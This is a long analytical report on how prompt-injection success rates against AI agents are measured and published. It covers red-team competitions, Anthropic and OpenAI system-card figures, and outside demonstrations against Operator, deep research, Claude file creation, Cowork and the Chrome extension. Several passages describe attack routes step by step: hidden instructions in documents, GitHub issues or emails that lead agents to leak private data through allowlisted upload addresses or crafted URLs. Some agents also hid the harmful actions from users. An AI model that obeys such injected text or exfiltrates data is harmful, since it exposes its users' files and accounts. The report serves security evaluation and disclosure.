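|---|---|
| Attempts in which it took the harmful action and hid it | 0.5% |
| Attempts in which it took the harmful action, hidden or not | About 2%, implied by the published figures |
| Replayed attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% |

The first and last rates come from the same attempts. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, so a 0.5% success rate implies about 60 successes. Those fell in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35.1%. A developer could truthfully advertise that the model resisted 99.5% of attacks, even though attackers succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios.

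The successes were also concentrated in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and no attempt succeeded in the other 24. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. With an independent 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would be 1 − 0.995³²⁴, or about 80%, so roughly 30 scenarios would have had a successful attack. With the same even spread, the success rate in the 13 scenarios would have been about 1.4% per attempt, nearly three times the headline figure. A security team would want to know which group its own use resembles.

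The choice of denominator also changes how models compare. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, 17 times the rate for Opus 4.5. By scenario, the gap is less than threefold, because at least one attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios. The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how much work an attack takes, while the rate per scenario is more useful for judging whether a determined attacker will eventually succeed.

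Participants could also test an attack before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes across all models were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Even a clearly defined success rate per attempt depends on who submits the attacks. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which people attacked the same task with and without a filter called PromptGuard. Against one Gemini model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks suspicious text can hardly make a model easier to fool, so it is more likely that the two challenges attracted different people, or people who submitted different numbers of hopeless attempts.

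Repeated attacks can also distort the count. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but kept attacks that differed by a few words. The largest group of similar attacks contained 63, all from one participant, and worked in 21 scenarios. Zorz (2026) reports a similar problem in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, where a large set of red-team attacks turns out to be one attack repeated many times. A developer that blocks thousands of such variants may have fixed only one weakness.

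### What counts as a success

The competition's official results counted an attack as successful only if the model also hid the harmful action from the user, which greatly lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate of 8.5%. The stricter rule makes sense for studying attacks that users won't notice. But a user whose files Claude deletes is harmed even if Claude mentions it afterwards, so counting all harmful actions gives a better measure of the harm.

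Scoring methods can produce different success rates even when the definition of success is fixed. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of many models, scored the same kind of attack runs with an AI judge and a set of rules. The AI judge counted 19.6% as successful, and the rules counted 15.4%. That difference is about as large as some of the improvements developers announce between models.

Researchers also have to decide whether an attempted action counts as a successful attack. In a small additional test, Saban put malicious text into the content of web pages, and current models began to comply in 5 of 20 cases. Login pages in the test environment stopped most of these attempts before any data could leave. The success rate is therefore 25% if every attempt counts, but much lower if the attacker must have obtained data. The higher rate is the better measure of the model, while the lower rate is the better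 measure of the product if the real product has the same barriers.

Kurakin and colleagues used a looser definition, under which any unrelated action counted as a successful attack. Even a harmless one qualified, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. They wanted to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. Argon's 34 failures out of 100 therefore don't mean that attackers could have stolen data in a third of cases. A model that follows a harmless injected instruction might well refuse to send a password.

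An average success rate can hide large differences in harm. CAISI's five tasks averaged 57%, but they ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage. Running a malicious program succeeded often and would also be highly damaging, because it could give the attacker control of the computer. An administrator who saw only the average would not know to address the malicious program first.

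### How independent the tests are

Most of these experiments involved the companies whose models they tested. Anthropic proposed the competition in which its Opus 4.5 came first, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the resulting paper. *The Attacker Moves Second* has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan, which hosted both large competitions, also sells testing to AI developers.

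The results still have value despite these ties. The organisers of the later competition hid the models' names from participants, which made it hard for them to favour a sponsor. Government institutes in Britain and the United States commented on the scoring, and the paper reports successful attacks on every sponsor's models. But the sponsors helped decide what the competition would measure. At the organisers' request, some providers also switched off the filters that normally surround their models, so the rates measure attacks on the models alone rather than on the products people use.

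Gray Swan's latest competition may test something closer to the products. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the competition offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and released new scenarios until 2 November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as "production agent harnesses", the software companies put around a model when they deploy it. Results from such a test could show how much of the risk remains with that software in place, which OpenAI's 2025 card for ChatGPT agent did not show.

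### The missing numbers outside the laboratory

The experiments measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often criminals try to attack ordinary users. Competitions cannot show the second figure because the organisers pay people to attack. If 0.5% of attacks on an assistant succeed, a user who encounters one attack a year has a 1 in 200 chance of falling victim that year. A user who encounters one every day has a chance of about 84%, if the attacks are independent.

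*BrowseSafe++* (2026) is somewhat more realistic than earlier tests of browser agents, which relied largely on attacks that researchers had invented. Most of its test cases are injections that people found in real use. It also pairs attacked pages with matching control pages, so a detector can't score well just by learning what unusual pages look like. However, the number of attacks in the test set doesn't show how common they are on the web.

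The experiments also don't measure losses such as stolen money or leaked client information, because every mailbox and bank account in them is simulated. The harm from a real attack depends on what the account contains, how soon someone notices and whether the action can be undone.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That is fair for attackers with equal skill and less information, but a more skilled attacker could exceed those rates. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fewer than 1% of attacks replayed from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Under the looser definition of attack success, Argon still failed in 34 scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself.

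### What a published rate needs beside it

To interpret an attack rate, a reader needs the following information:

- Who or what carried out the attacks, what they knew about the defences, and how much time or computing they could spend changing an attack that had failed.
- How many attempts the attacker had at each target, with the success rate after one attempt and after the last.
- The number of successes, attempts and scenarios, and the reasons for leaving any out.
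- Whether the test covered the model or the whole product, and which permissions, connectors and safeguards were on.
- What each success would have cost a real user, reported by type of harm.
- The version of the model and product, and the date of the test.
- Whether anyone outside the company checked the result, who paid them, and whether they could see the attacks themselves.

A developer could supply much of this in one table listing, for each scenario, the attacker's goal, the number of attempts and the first attempt that succeeded, if any did. Readers could then calculate the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within one, ten or a hundred attempts, and give more weight to the goals that worried them. The tested configuration matters just as much, because an accurate rate for different settings could lead an administrator to approve a setup nobody had tested.

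One objection to publishing details is that they help attackers, which is why OpenAI withheld the attacks that testers had used on ChatGPT agent. The objection is strong for the text of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. A developer that published such attacks would endanger its competitors' users as well as its own, but could repair only its own product. The researchers released only 95 attacks, which had all worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

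Results are hard to check when researchers don't publish their attacks. Saban reviewed six earlier papers with high attack success rates and found that, in four of them, the researchers had tested a model that is no longer available and had not released the attack text, so nobody can now repeat those tests. Nasr and colleagues published their methods despite the risk of misuse, arguing that letting people rely on defences that only appear to work would be more dangerous.

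Developers can publish almost everything on the list without the attack text, as OpenAI did for its biology tests. The breakdown by type of harm carries the most risk, since it could show criminals which goals are easiest to achieve. A developer could use broad categories such as theft, deletion and unwanted purchases, or delay publishing it until the worst weaknesses are fixed.

Gray Swan gave the full competition data to the British and American institutes, and CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own tests. A developer could likewise give an institute the attacks used against a new feature and ask it to rerun them and publish the success rate.

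## Later tests by the same developers

Anthropic has published two retests of Claude's browser extension, one in November 2025 and one at the extension's general release in August 2026, and has included further results in its models' system cards. OpenAI described one round of improvements to its Atlas browser and later published attack rates for the models behind ChatGPT. Both developers changed their tests, so the newer figures are often hard to compare with the older ones.

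### The November 2025 results

Anthropic published its second set of browser results on 24 November 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4.5. It tested four models, each in three settings: no safeguards, the safeguards from the extension's August launch, and improved safeguards. Its automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Model alone | August safeguards | Improved safeguards |
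|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards made much more difference than the new model. Under the August safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 lowered the rate of successful attacks from 10.7% to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4 and improving the safeguards lowered it to 2.0%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* credited Opus 4.5 with reducing successful attacks to 1%, but the model alone still failed 8% of the time.

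The August safeguards had cut the attack rate by more than half on the August test cases. Against the November attacker, they stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would have worked on Sonnet 4 and only one in twenty of those that would have worked on Opus 4.5. This comparison is rough because Anthropic never named the model it tested in August.

Anthropic filled some of the gaps in its first post by naming the models and giving sample sizes of about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each rate. It did not publish the share of environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded. At 100 attempts per environment, the larger samples imply at least 32 environments. The 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5 implies between 31 and 45 successes, which could all have come from one environment or been spread across nearly all of them.

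Anthropic also wrote in the post that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems. All the rates in the table came from an automated system, so by Anthropic's account a skilled human attacker could probably have done better. Anthropic said the improvements informed its decision to move the extension from research preview to beta.

### From 1.4% to 16.7%

By August 2026 Anthropic had retired the first test, reporting that no attack in it succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the extra safeguards off. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. When Anthropic ran the older Opus 4.5 on the new test with the strongest safeguards it had in November 2025, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the rate published that month.

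| | Test published in November 2025 | Harder test published in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Source of the attacks | Automated attacker combining known techniques | Professional red-teamers |
| Extended thinking | Off | On |
| Attempts per environment | 100 | 10, according to the system cards |
| Judge of success | A grader model, since withdrawn | A program that checks the environment, according to the system cards |

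Anthropic disclosed several of these changes in the August post, including the stronger attacks. It explained that it had switched on extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before acting, because users can't turn thinking off in Fable 5. It had also replaced the grader for the old test with one that produces fewer false positives. Anthropic gave the number of environments and attempts in the system cards, where it also disclosed that the red-teamers developed their attacks against another model, Opus 4.7.

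The stronger attacks probably account for most of the rise. The new grading is unlikely to explain it, because a stricter judge would lower the rate. Thinking might explain some of the rise, since it raised the rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards from 17.8% to 31.5% on the harder test. But thinking made little difference to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic did not publish a result for Opus 4.5 on the harder test with thinking off.

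The safeguards' loss of effectiveness is more worrying than the rise in successful attacks. In the November test, the safeguards stopped more than four in five of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.5 alone. In the harder test, they lowered the attack success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Had they worked as well as before, the rate would have been about 3%. If Anthropic made about 1,300 attempts in each setting, as in its system cards, the drop from 17.6% to 16.7% could be due to chance.

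The safeguards of August and November 2025 each did well in the test published with them and poorly in the next one, probably because the developers had built them to stop the kinds of attack they knew about, and the test used the same kinds. Someone who installed the extension in December 2025 because of the 1.4% figure would have been relying on a number that held for familiar attacks. The product they installed was about as weak against skilled professionals as the model inside it.

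The figures also can't form one trend, because changes in the tests would largely explain its shape. A line through 23.6%, 11.2%, 1.4% and 0% would show steady progress towards safety, while adding the 16.7% would make the defences appear to get much worse and then improve again. Scores can't be converted between the old and new tests either, because the harder test affected models very differently. Opus 5 went from 0% on the old test to 3.8% on the new one without safeguards. The Anthropic system card for Opus 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 29.7% on the harder test without safeguards. Anthropic also applies Mythos 5's results on attacks against agents to Fable 5, and no attack in the old test had worked on Fable 5.

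Comparisons within the harder test are more reliable and show real improvement. Without safeguards, the rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. With the best safeguards of each period, it fell from 16.7% to zero. With the current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 either, and the rate for Fable 5 was 0.3%. Anthropic checked the successful attacks against Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in "low-severity scenarios", though it did not describe them.

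The improvement was not steady during 2026, however. The August post skips the models between Opus 4.5 and the newest generation. The system cards include them and appear to use the same test, since they give Opus 5 a rate of 3.7%. Without safeguards and with thinking on, attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, both well above the 17.6% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 was at a disadvantage because the red-teamers had worked against it directly.

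### Three rates for Opus 4.8

Anthropic has published three different browser attack rates for Opus 4.8. Its system card gives 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, while the help page for the extension gives "less than 0.08%". All three can be correct, because the safeguards changed after Anthropic released the model.

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, thinking on | Scenarios with at least one success |
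|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Those in use at the release of Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| Updated safeguards | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

The last row comes from the Sonnet 5 card, where Anthropic retested Opus 4.8 with safeguards introduced with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic calls the same setting "auto mode" in the Opus 5 card. It uses probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, to look for injected instructions in what Claude reads, and a classifier to block dangerous actions before they run. With 129 environments and ten attempts in each, one success is 1 ÷ 1,290, or 0.0775%, which explains the wording "less than 0.08%".

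The help page still describes the test incorrectly. Anthropic attributes the figure on the page to internal testing that "combines known effective attack techniques", which is how it described the automated attacker of November 2025, but the number almost certainly comes from the red-teamers' attacks. Someone reading only the help page would therefore think the test was easier than it was. The page also omits the 31.5% and the newer models that did better.

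The 0.08% rate is based on one success, so the true rate for attacks like these could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The fall from 0.5% also reflects a drop from only six or seven successes to one. With thinking off, the older safeguards stopped every attack and the updated ones let one through, a difference that is almost certainly due to chance.

The safeguards made a much clearer difference for Sonnet 4.6. With the safeguards in use when Anthropic released Opus 4.8, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on still succeeded in 23.6% of attempts and 46.5% of scenarios. The updated safeguards reduced the success rate to 1.16% of attempts. Anthropic had said in August 2025 that a success rate of 11.2% was too high for general release. The 23.6% rate comes from a harder test, so it doesn't prove that the product had become less safe, but by then anyone on a paid plan could use the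 extension. Anthropic published the 23.6% rate in a comparison row of the Opus 4.8 card, where Sonnet 4.6 users had little reason to look.

The newer rates, unlike those from August 2025, apply to the side panel's default mode, in which the action classifier runs. Since the Opus 5 card, Anthropic has also run the browser test inside Claude Cowork and published the attack rate.

Some people still use settings that the tests did not cover. On the help page, Anthropic suggests "Manually approve" for people who want to review every action, but gives no attack rate for that mode. In Enterprise organisations that have not enabled Cowork in the cloud, the extension uses an older side panel, so administrators there can't assume that results from Cowork apply.

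### How much a 0% rate covers

Anthropic reported no successful browser attacks against Opus 5 in auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal. The result is better than the 0% reported in August 2025, which had no stated sample size. With no successes in 1,290 attempts, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.2% of attempts, or 2.3% of scenarios if each scenario is counted only once.

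Those limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The red-teamers had looked for attacks that worked on Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed those attacks against newer models with newer safeguards. In the browser test, nobody studied why an attack had failed against auto mode and then tried again. Anthropic still called this an "adaptive evaluation" in the Opus 5 card, but in the card for Fable 5.1, a later model, it dropped the word "adaptive" and explained how it had reused the attacks.

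The Fable 5.1 card also reports results from a stronger automated attacker that Gray Swan trained for coding tasks. Without safeguards, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the old attacker to 90.93% with the new one. With the probes on, it rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, and the new attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. The test also left out the classifier that checks actions in auto mode, which would probably have stopped more attacks.

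The Opus 5 results are somewhat reassuring. The probes stopped about 85% of the old attacker's successes and 80% of the new one's, so they remained effective, unlike the earlier browser safeguards. For Sonnet 5 with thinking on, though, the share fell from 70% to about 19%. Neither result shows how auto mode would perform against a stronger attacker in the browser, but together they are a good reason not to consider the problem solved.

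Anthropic changed the browser test again for Fable 5.1, cutting it from 129 environments to 110 and raising the models' reasoning effort. The rate for Opus 5 without safeguards fell from 3.70% to 2.09%, and Sonnet 5's fell from 0.93% to 0.28%. The models were the same, so the drops came from the changes to the test or from chance. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 2.64% without safeguards and 0% in auto mode. Searches in early December 2026 found no browser results for its successor, Fable 5.2.

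The card also revealed that Anthropic passes some requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model when a safety classifier detects possible cybersecurity or biology content. In the browser test, this sent 11% of attempts to Opus 4.8, and those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards. That is roughly one success in six attempts handled by Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than one in a hundred handled by Fable 5.1. The only successful attack on Fable 5 in auto mode also followed a switch to Opus 4.8.

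A person who picks the newest model for its security may therefore get the weaknesses of an older one. An attacker might try to trigger the switch by adding cybersecurity language to a page. Anthropic does not report testing this in the browser section, but when discussing its coding tests, it says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

### OpenAI's updates

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened Atlas after using an automated attacker to find a new class of attacks. The attacker is a language model that proposes a hidden instruction. A simulator then shows how the browser agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and the attacker revises the instruction and tries again before settling on a final version. Outsiders cannot see this reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before criminals do.

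In OpenAI's example, an attacker plants an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to write a resignation letter. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, sends the resignation to the user's chief executive and never writes the reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It also changed safeguards outside the model.

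The post explains the method well and its example is memorable, but OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after the update. Anthropic had published both four weeks earlier. OpenAI wrote that the attacks could guide an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", but readers can't tell whether the new version resisted most of the attacks or only some. OpenAI had disclosed more about Operator and ChatGPT agent, whose system cards at least included results for the model alone.

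OpenAI resumed publishing prompt-injection rates with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July 2026, the day it released ChatGPT Work. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Sol scored 1.000 at launch for attacks through connectors and 0.910 for attacks through function calls, which models use to operate other software. A score of 0.910 means about 9% of the attacks worked.

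On 3 August, OpenAI added results from harder tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol's indirect rate was about 75 times its rate for direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction and which succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

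The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming model. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had said the opposite, that human red-teamers did better than automated ones. But OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, so GPT-5.6 may do worse against a different attacker.

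The averages can also hide the attacks that work best. According to TechRepublic, a GPT-Red technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. That is a large improvement, but the technique's success rate against Sol could still be more than twice Sol's average.

Gray Swan tested the same three models with attacks from its public competitions and got the opposite ranking. Anthropic published those results in its card for Opus 5.

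| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average rate | Gray Swan's test, chance of a success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The columns measure different things, so the numbers in a row are not expected to match, but the models should rank in a similar order if both tests measured the same kind of resistance. A company choosing a model for an agent would pick Luna from OpenAI's results and Sol from Gray Swan's. OpenAI's three rates are close together, so their order might change in another run. The gaps between Gray Swan's rates are much larger, and its attacks had already worked on several models. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a table that ranks its own model first, though Gray Swan built the test with two government institutes and several developers.

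Three days after adding the new rates, OpenAI released different versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with a separate card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). The card's only prompt-injection score is for Sol, which scored 1.000, the maximum, on known attacks through connectors. An earlier ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had already scored 1.000, so this test could no longer show any improvement. In the same passage, OpenAI mentions stronger attacks aimed at search and function calls but gives no separate scores for them. ChatGPT Work and Codex kept the July versions, so the right card for "GPT-5.6 Sol" depends on the product.

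In its system card for the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It repeats the claim in its safety overview and mentions further tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings. The claim is plausible given how quickly these models have improved. But the opposite rankings of Sol, Terra and Luna show that such a comparison depends on the attacks used. Sol was also the weakest of the three in OpenAI's own indirect tests.

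### Whether the updates reach the people who need them

Anthropic's updates have been more useful than its first disclosure, mainly because it retested an old product with harder attacks. The figure for Opus 4.5 rose from 1.4% to 16.7%, an increase the original test could not have revealed, however carefully it was run. Anthropic could have reported results only for its new models and left 1.4% as the latest figure for the old one. Publishing the higher figure showed readers how much a developer's own test can understate the risk from a better attacker.

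But Anthropic published the higher figure about nine months after the 1.4%, when it had already replaced the model and the safeguards. People deciding whether to install the extension in the meantime could not use that figure. Weaknesses in a first disclosure matter even if the developer corrects them later, because it is what users have when they make that decision. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 card sooner, in August, 25 days after publishing it and while the models were still in use.

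An update that changes the test and reports only new models is less useful, because readers can't tell whether the product improved. Developers could mostly solve this by running at least one old model and one old set of safeguards on each new test. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.5. In the Fable 5.1 card, it retested several recent models, but none from before the current generation.

Moving results into system cards has helped security teams. VentureBeat noted that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates attack rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards, showing large differences that a single overall rate would have hidden. No attack succeeded against the model in a coding test, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Unlike the November 2025 post,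 the browser tables in later cards give both the share of scenarios and the share of attempts in which attacks succeeded.

Regular publication also exposes mistakes. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported Gray Swan's finding that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had run with thinking on. For Opus 5 operating a graphical interface, the correction raised the published rate without thinking from 0.39% to 3.57%. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but anyone who relied on the Opus 5 card would have had to read another model's card to learn of the correction.

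It is harder for ordinary users of a feature to find the results that apply to them. The Opus 4.6 card is 212 pages long, and its title names a model rather than a product. Someone who wants to know how safe the Chrome extension is must find out which model it uses, find that model's card and work out which row and column apply to their settings. If Anthropic has since improved the safeguards, the relevant result may be in a later card, as it was for Opus 4.8. The general-release post was much easier to find and read, but it omitted the results for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

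The cards also follow Anthropic's test categories of coding, tool use, graphical computer use and browser use, none of which closely matches file creation. An administrator can now find Cowork's attack rate in a browser to two decimal places, but would have to guess which published rate, if any, applies to a supplier's invoice.

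## Attacks that outsiders demonstrated after launch

Outside researchers have shown that a malicious document can make Claude leak a user's files, though nobody has published an attack rate for Claude handling a supplier's invoice. Other researchers have hijacked Operator, ChatGPT's deep research mode and Claude's browser extension. Each demonstration helps check what the developer had published about the feature.

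| Feature attacked | Had the developer named the type of attack? | The data at risk? | The way out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Only in passing | No |
| Deep research | Yes | Yes, with a different example | Yes, but OpenAI described it as closed |
| Claude file creation | Yes | Yes | Only as an approved address |
| Claude Cowork | Yes | Yes, on the help page | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Partly | Partly |

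### Operator and the text box

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported an attack on Operator to OpenAI within about a week of Operator's launch. He described it in *ChatGPT Operator*, a February 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He planted instructions in a GitHub issue, which strangers can create on most projects. When he asked Operator to look into the issue, it opened a site where the user was logged in, copied private details from the account settings and typed them into a page he controlled. He obtained an email address from the forum Hacker News, and a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

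Operator often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing. Rehberger's page captured the text as Operator typed it, so Operator didn't need to submit anything. OpenAI had reported in the system card that Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time across 607 tasks that required it. That test covered only actions OpenAI already considered risky, which apparently did not include typing.

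In the card, OpenAI had warned of malicious websites and emails and predicted that attackers would invent new methods. It mentioned leaks of sensitive information only as a mistake Operator might make on sites such as email services.

Despite its 99% recall, the injection monitor also caught only some of Rehberger's attempts. When he returned a few days later with refined versions, they often worked at first. Most of the warnings he saw were too generic to show which website or instruction had caused them. OpenAI had once updated the monitor within a day, but Rehberger's demonstrations kept working for about two weeks after he submitted them. They then stopped working, and he could not find out what OpenAI had changed. In May 2025 OpenAI described the monitor as unchanged, so the improvement may have been elsewhere.

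### The email that worked half the time

In March 2026 OpenAI published a success rate for an attack that outsiders had reported. OpenAI's example of social engineering, an email about a restructuring, had worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new employee. The text matches an email in *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware's description of an attack on deep research with a Gmail account connected.

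The email told the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and open a URL containing them, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The request came from OpenAI's own servers, so the user saw nothing unusual and an employer's network monitoring could not detect it.

Radware reported a success rate of 100% "in repeated tests". Neither company gave the number of attempts. If there were few, chance could explain much of the difference, since an attack with a true success rate of 50% will work four times in a row about 6% of the time. The companies may also have tested different versions of the email. Both rates describe a finished attack aimed at a suitable request. Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. The researchers changed the attack several times before it worked reliably, and they could read parts of the agent's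 reasoning, which helped.

The results in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) imply that only 2 of the 1,166 attacks in its own tests, or about 0.2%, succeeded against the final model. Those attacks were meant to make the model write a phrase such as "access granted", recommend a website or give some other irrelevant answer. None was meant to steal data, so the low rate did not show how well the model would resist Radware's attack. OpenAI did caution that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than its tests.

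OpenAI had also named data theft as a risk in the card and described the method Radware later used, which was to put private data in a web address. OpenAI wrote that it did not allow deep research to construct or visit arbitrary addresses. Four months later, Radware found no such limit on the addresses the agent could open directly. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule in the meantime, or the rule may never have covered every tool. For a security team, this was worse than a missing warning because the card gave them a reason to believe that this method was blocked.

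Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. OpenAI now uses a check called Safe Url, which also covers deep research. It checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party information obtained in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

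### The approved address in Claude's sandbox

Anthropic came close to describing in advance an attack on its file creation feature. On 25 October 2025, four days after the feature became generally available on paid plans, Rehberger reported that he could steal a user's data through an address on Anthropic's approved list. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the user only had to ask Claude to summarise a document from the attacker. Hidden instructions made Claude copy the user's latest chat into a file and upload it through Anthropic's file-storage service to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's access key. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and an attacker could make several.

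The allowlist worked as Anthropic had designed it. It checked that the data was going to Anthropic, but not whose Anthropic account would receive it.

Anthropic had warned of this kind of theft on the help page and listed its own address first there, but it did not point out that data could leave through that address. To predict the attack, a reader also had to know that the address accepts uploads from anyone with a key. Anthropic knew this, as would programmers who use its service, but an administrator deciding whether the finance department may create spreadsheets probably would not.

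The setting's name made the omission worse. Rehberger found that Anthropic called the default "Package managers only", and Anthropic wrote on the help page that it "balances functionality with security". Someone who relied on the name would have believed that the sandbox could reach only software repositories, not Anthropic's file-storage service.

The attack reached the stolen chat through a recent feature that lets Claude refer to past conversations. Anthropic's examples of data at risk did not include past chats, although its general wording covered them. OpenAI had avoided this risk in ChatGPT agent by launching it without memory.

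Publishing the list was still useful, because Rehberger found the weakness by reading it. Willison's launch-day guess about GitHub was right about the kind of weakness but wrong about the address. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other addresses on the list would allow similar thefts.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope because it considered the issue a matter of model safety. Rehberger disagreed, writing: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reported that Anthropic changed its position after he published the attack. On 30 October, the company confirmed that such reports were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error. Accepting the report did not fix the weakness, for which Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate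 only with the logged-in user's own account.

### The same weakness in Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026, eleven weeks after Rehberger's report. Two days later the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed that Cowork had the same weakness.

In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file that is supposed to help Claude analyse them. The file contains instructions in text too small and pale to see. Claude follows them and uploads the largest document available, a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account. Cowork never asks the user for approval. PromptArmor ran this attack against Claude Haiku, a smaller model. It also got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a different scenario involving a software developer. It gave no success rate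 for either attack.

Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) listed the advice on Cowork's support page at the time. Keeping sensitive files away from Claude would have prevented the theft, but Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their files. Limiting internet access to trusted sites would not have helped, because the upload went to an Anthropic address that Cowork already allowed. To catch the theft by monitoring Claude for suspicious actions, a user would have had to expand a block labelled "Running command", read the command and realise that an upload to Anthropic was a theft.

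Anthropic had less excuse for omitting this route from Cowork's warning than from the original help page. In September 2025 it was one of many possible routes. By January 2026 Anthropic had accepted a report of a working attack, and Rehberger had already described the method in public, so a warning would have given attackers little new information. A general warning about prompt injection is reasonable for dangers that a developer cannot specify, but it understates the risk from a route the developer knows is open.

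Anthropic may not have realised that the report applied to Cowork, which would explain the omission. Rehberger had attacked a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, whereas Cowork ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic had also built Cowork in about a week and a half, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Even so, administrators who relied on Cowork's support page would have known less about this route than readers of a blog post about a different product.

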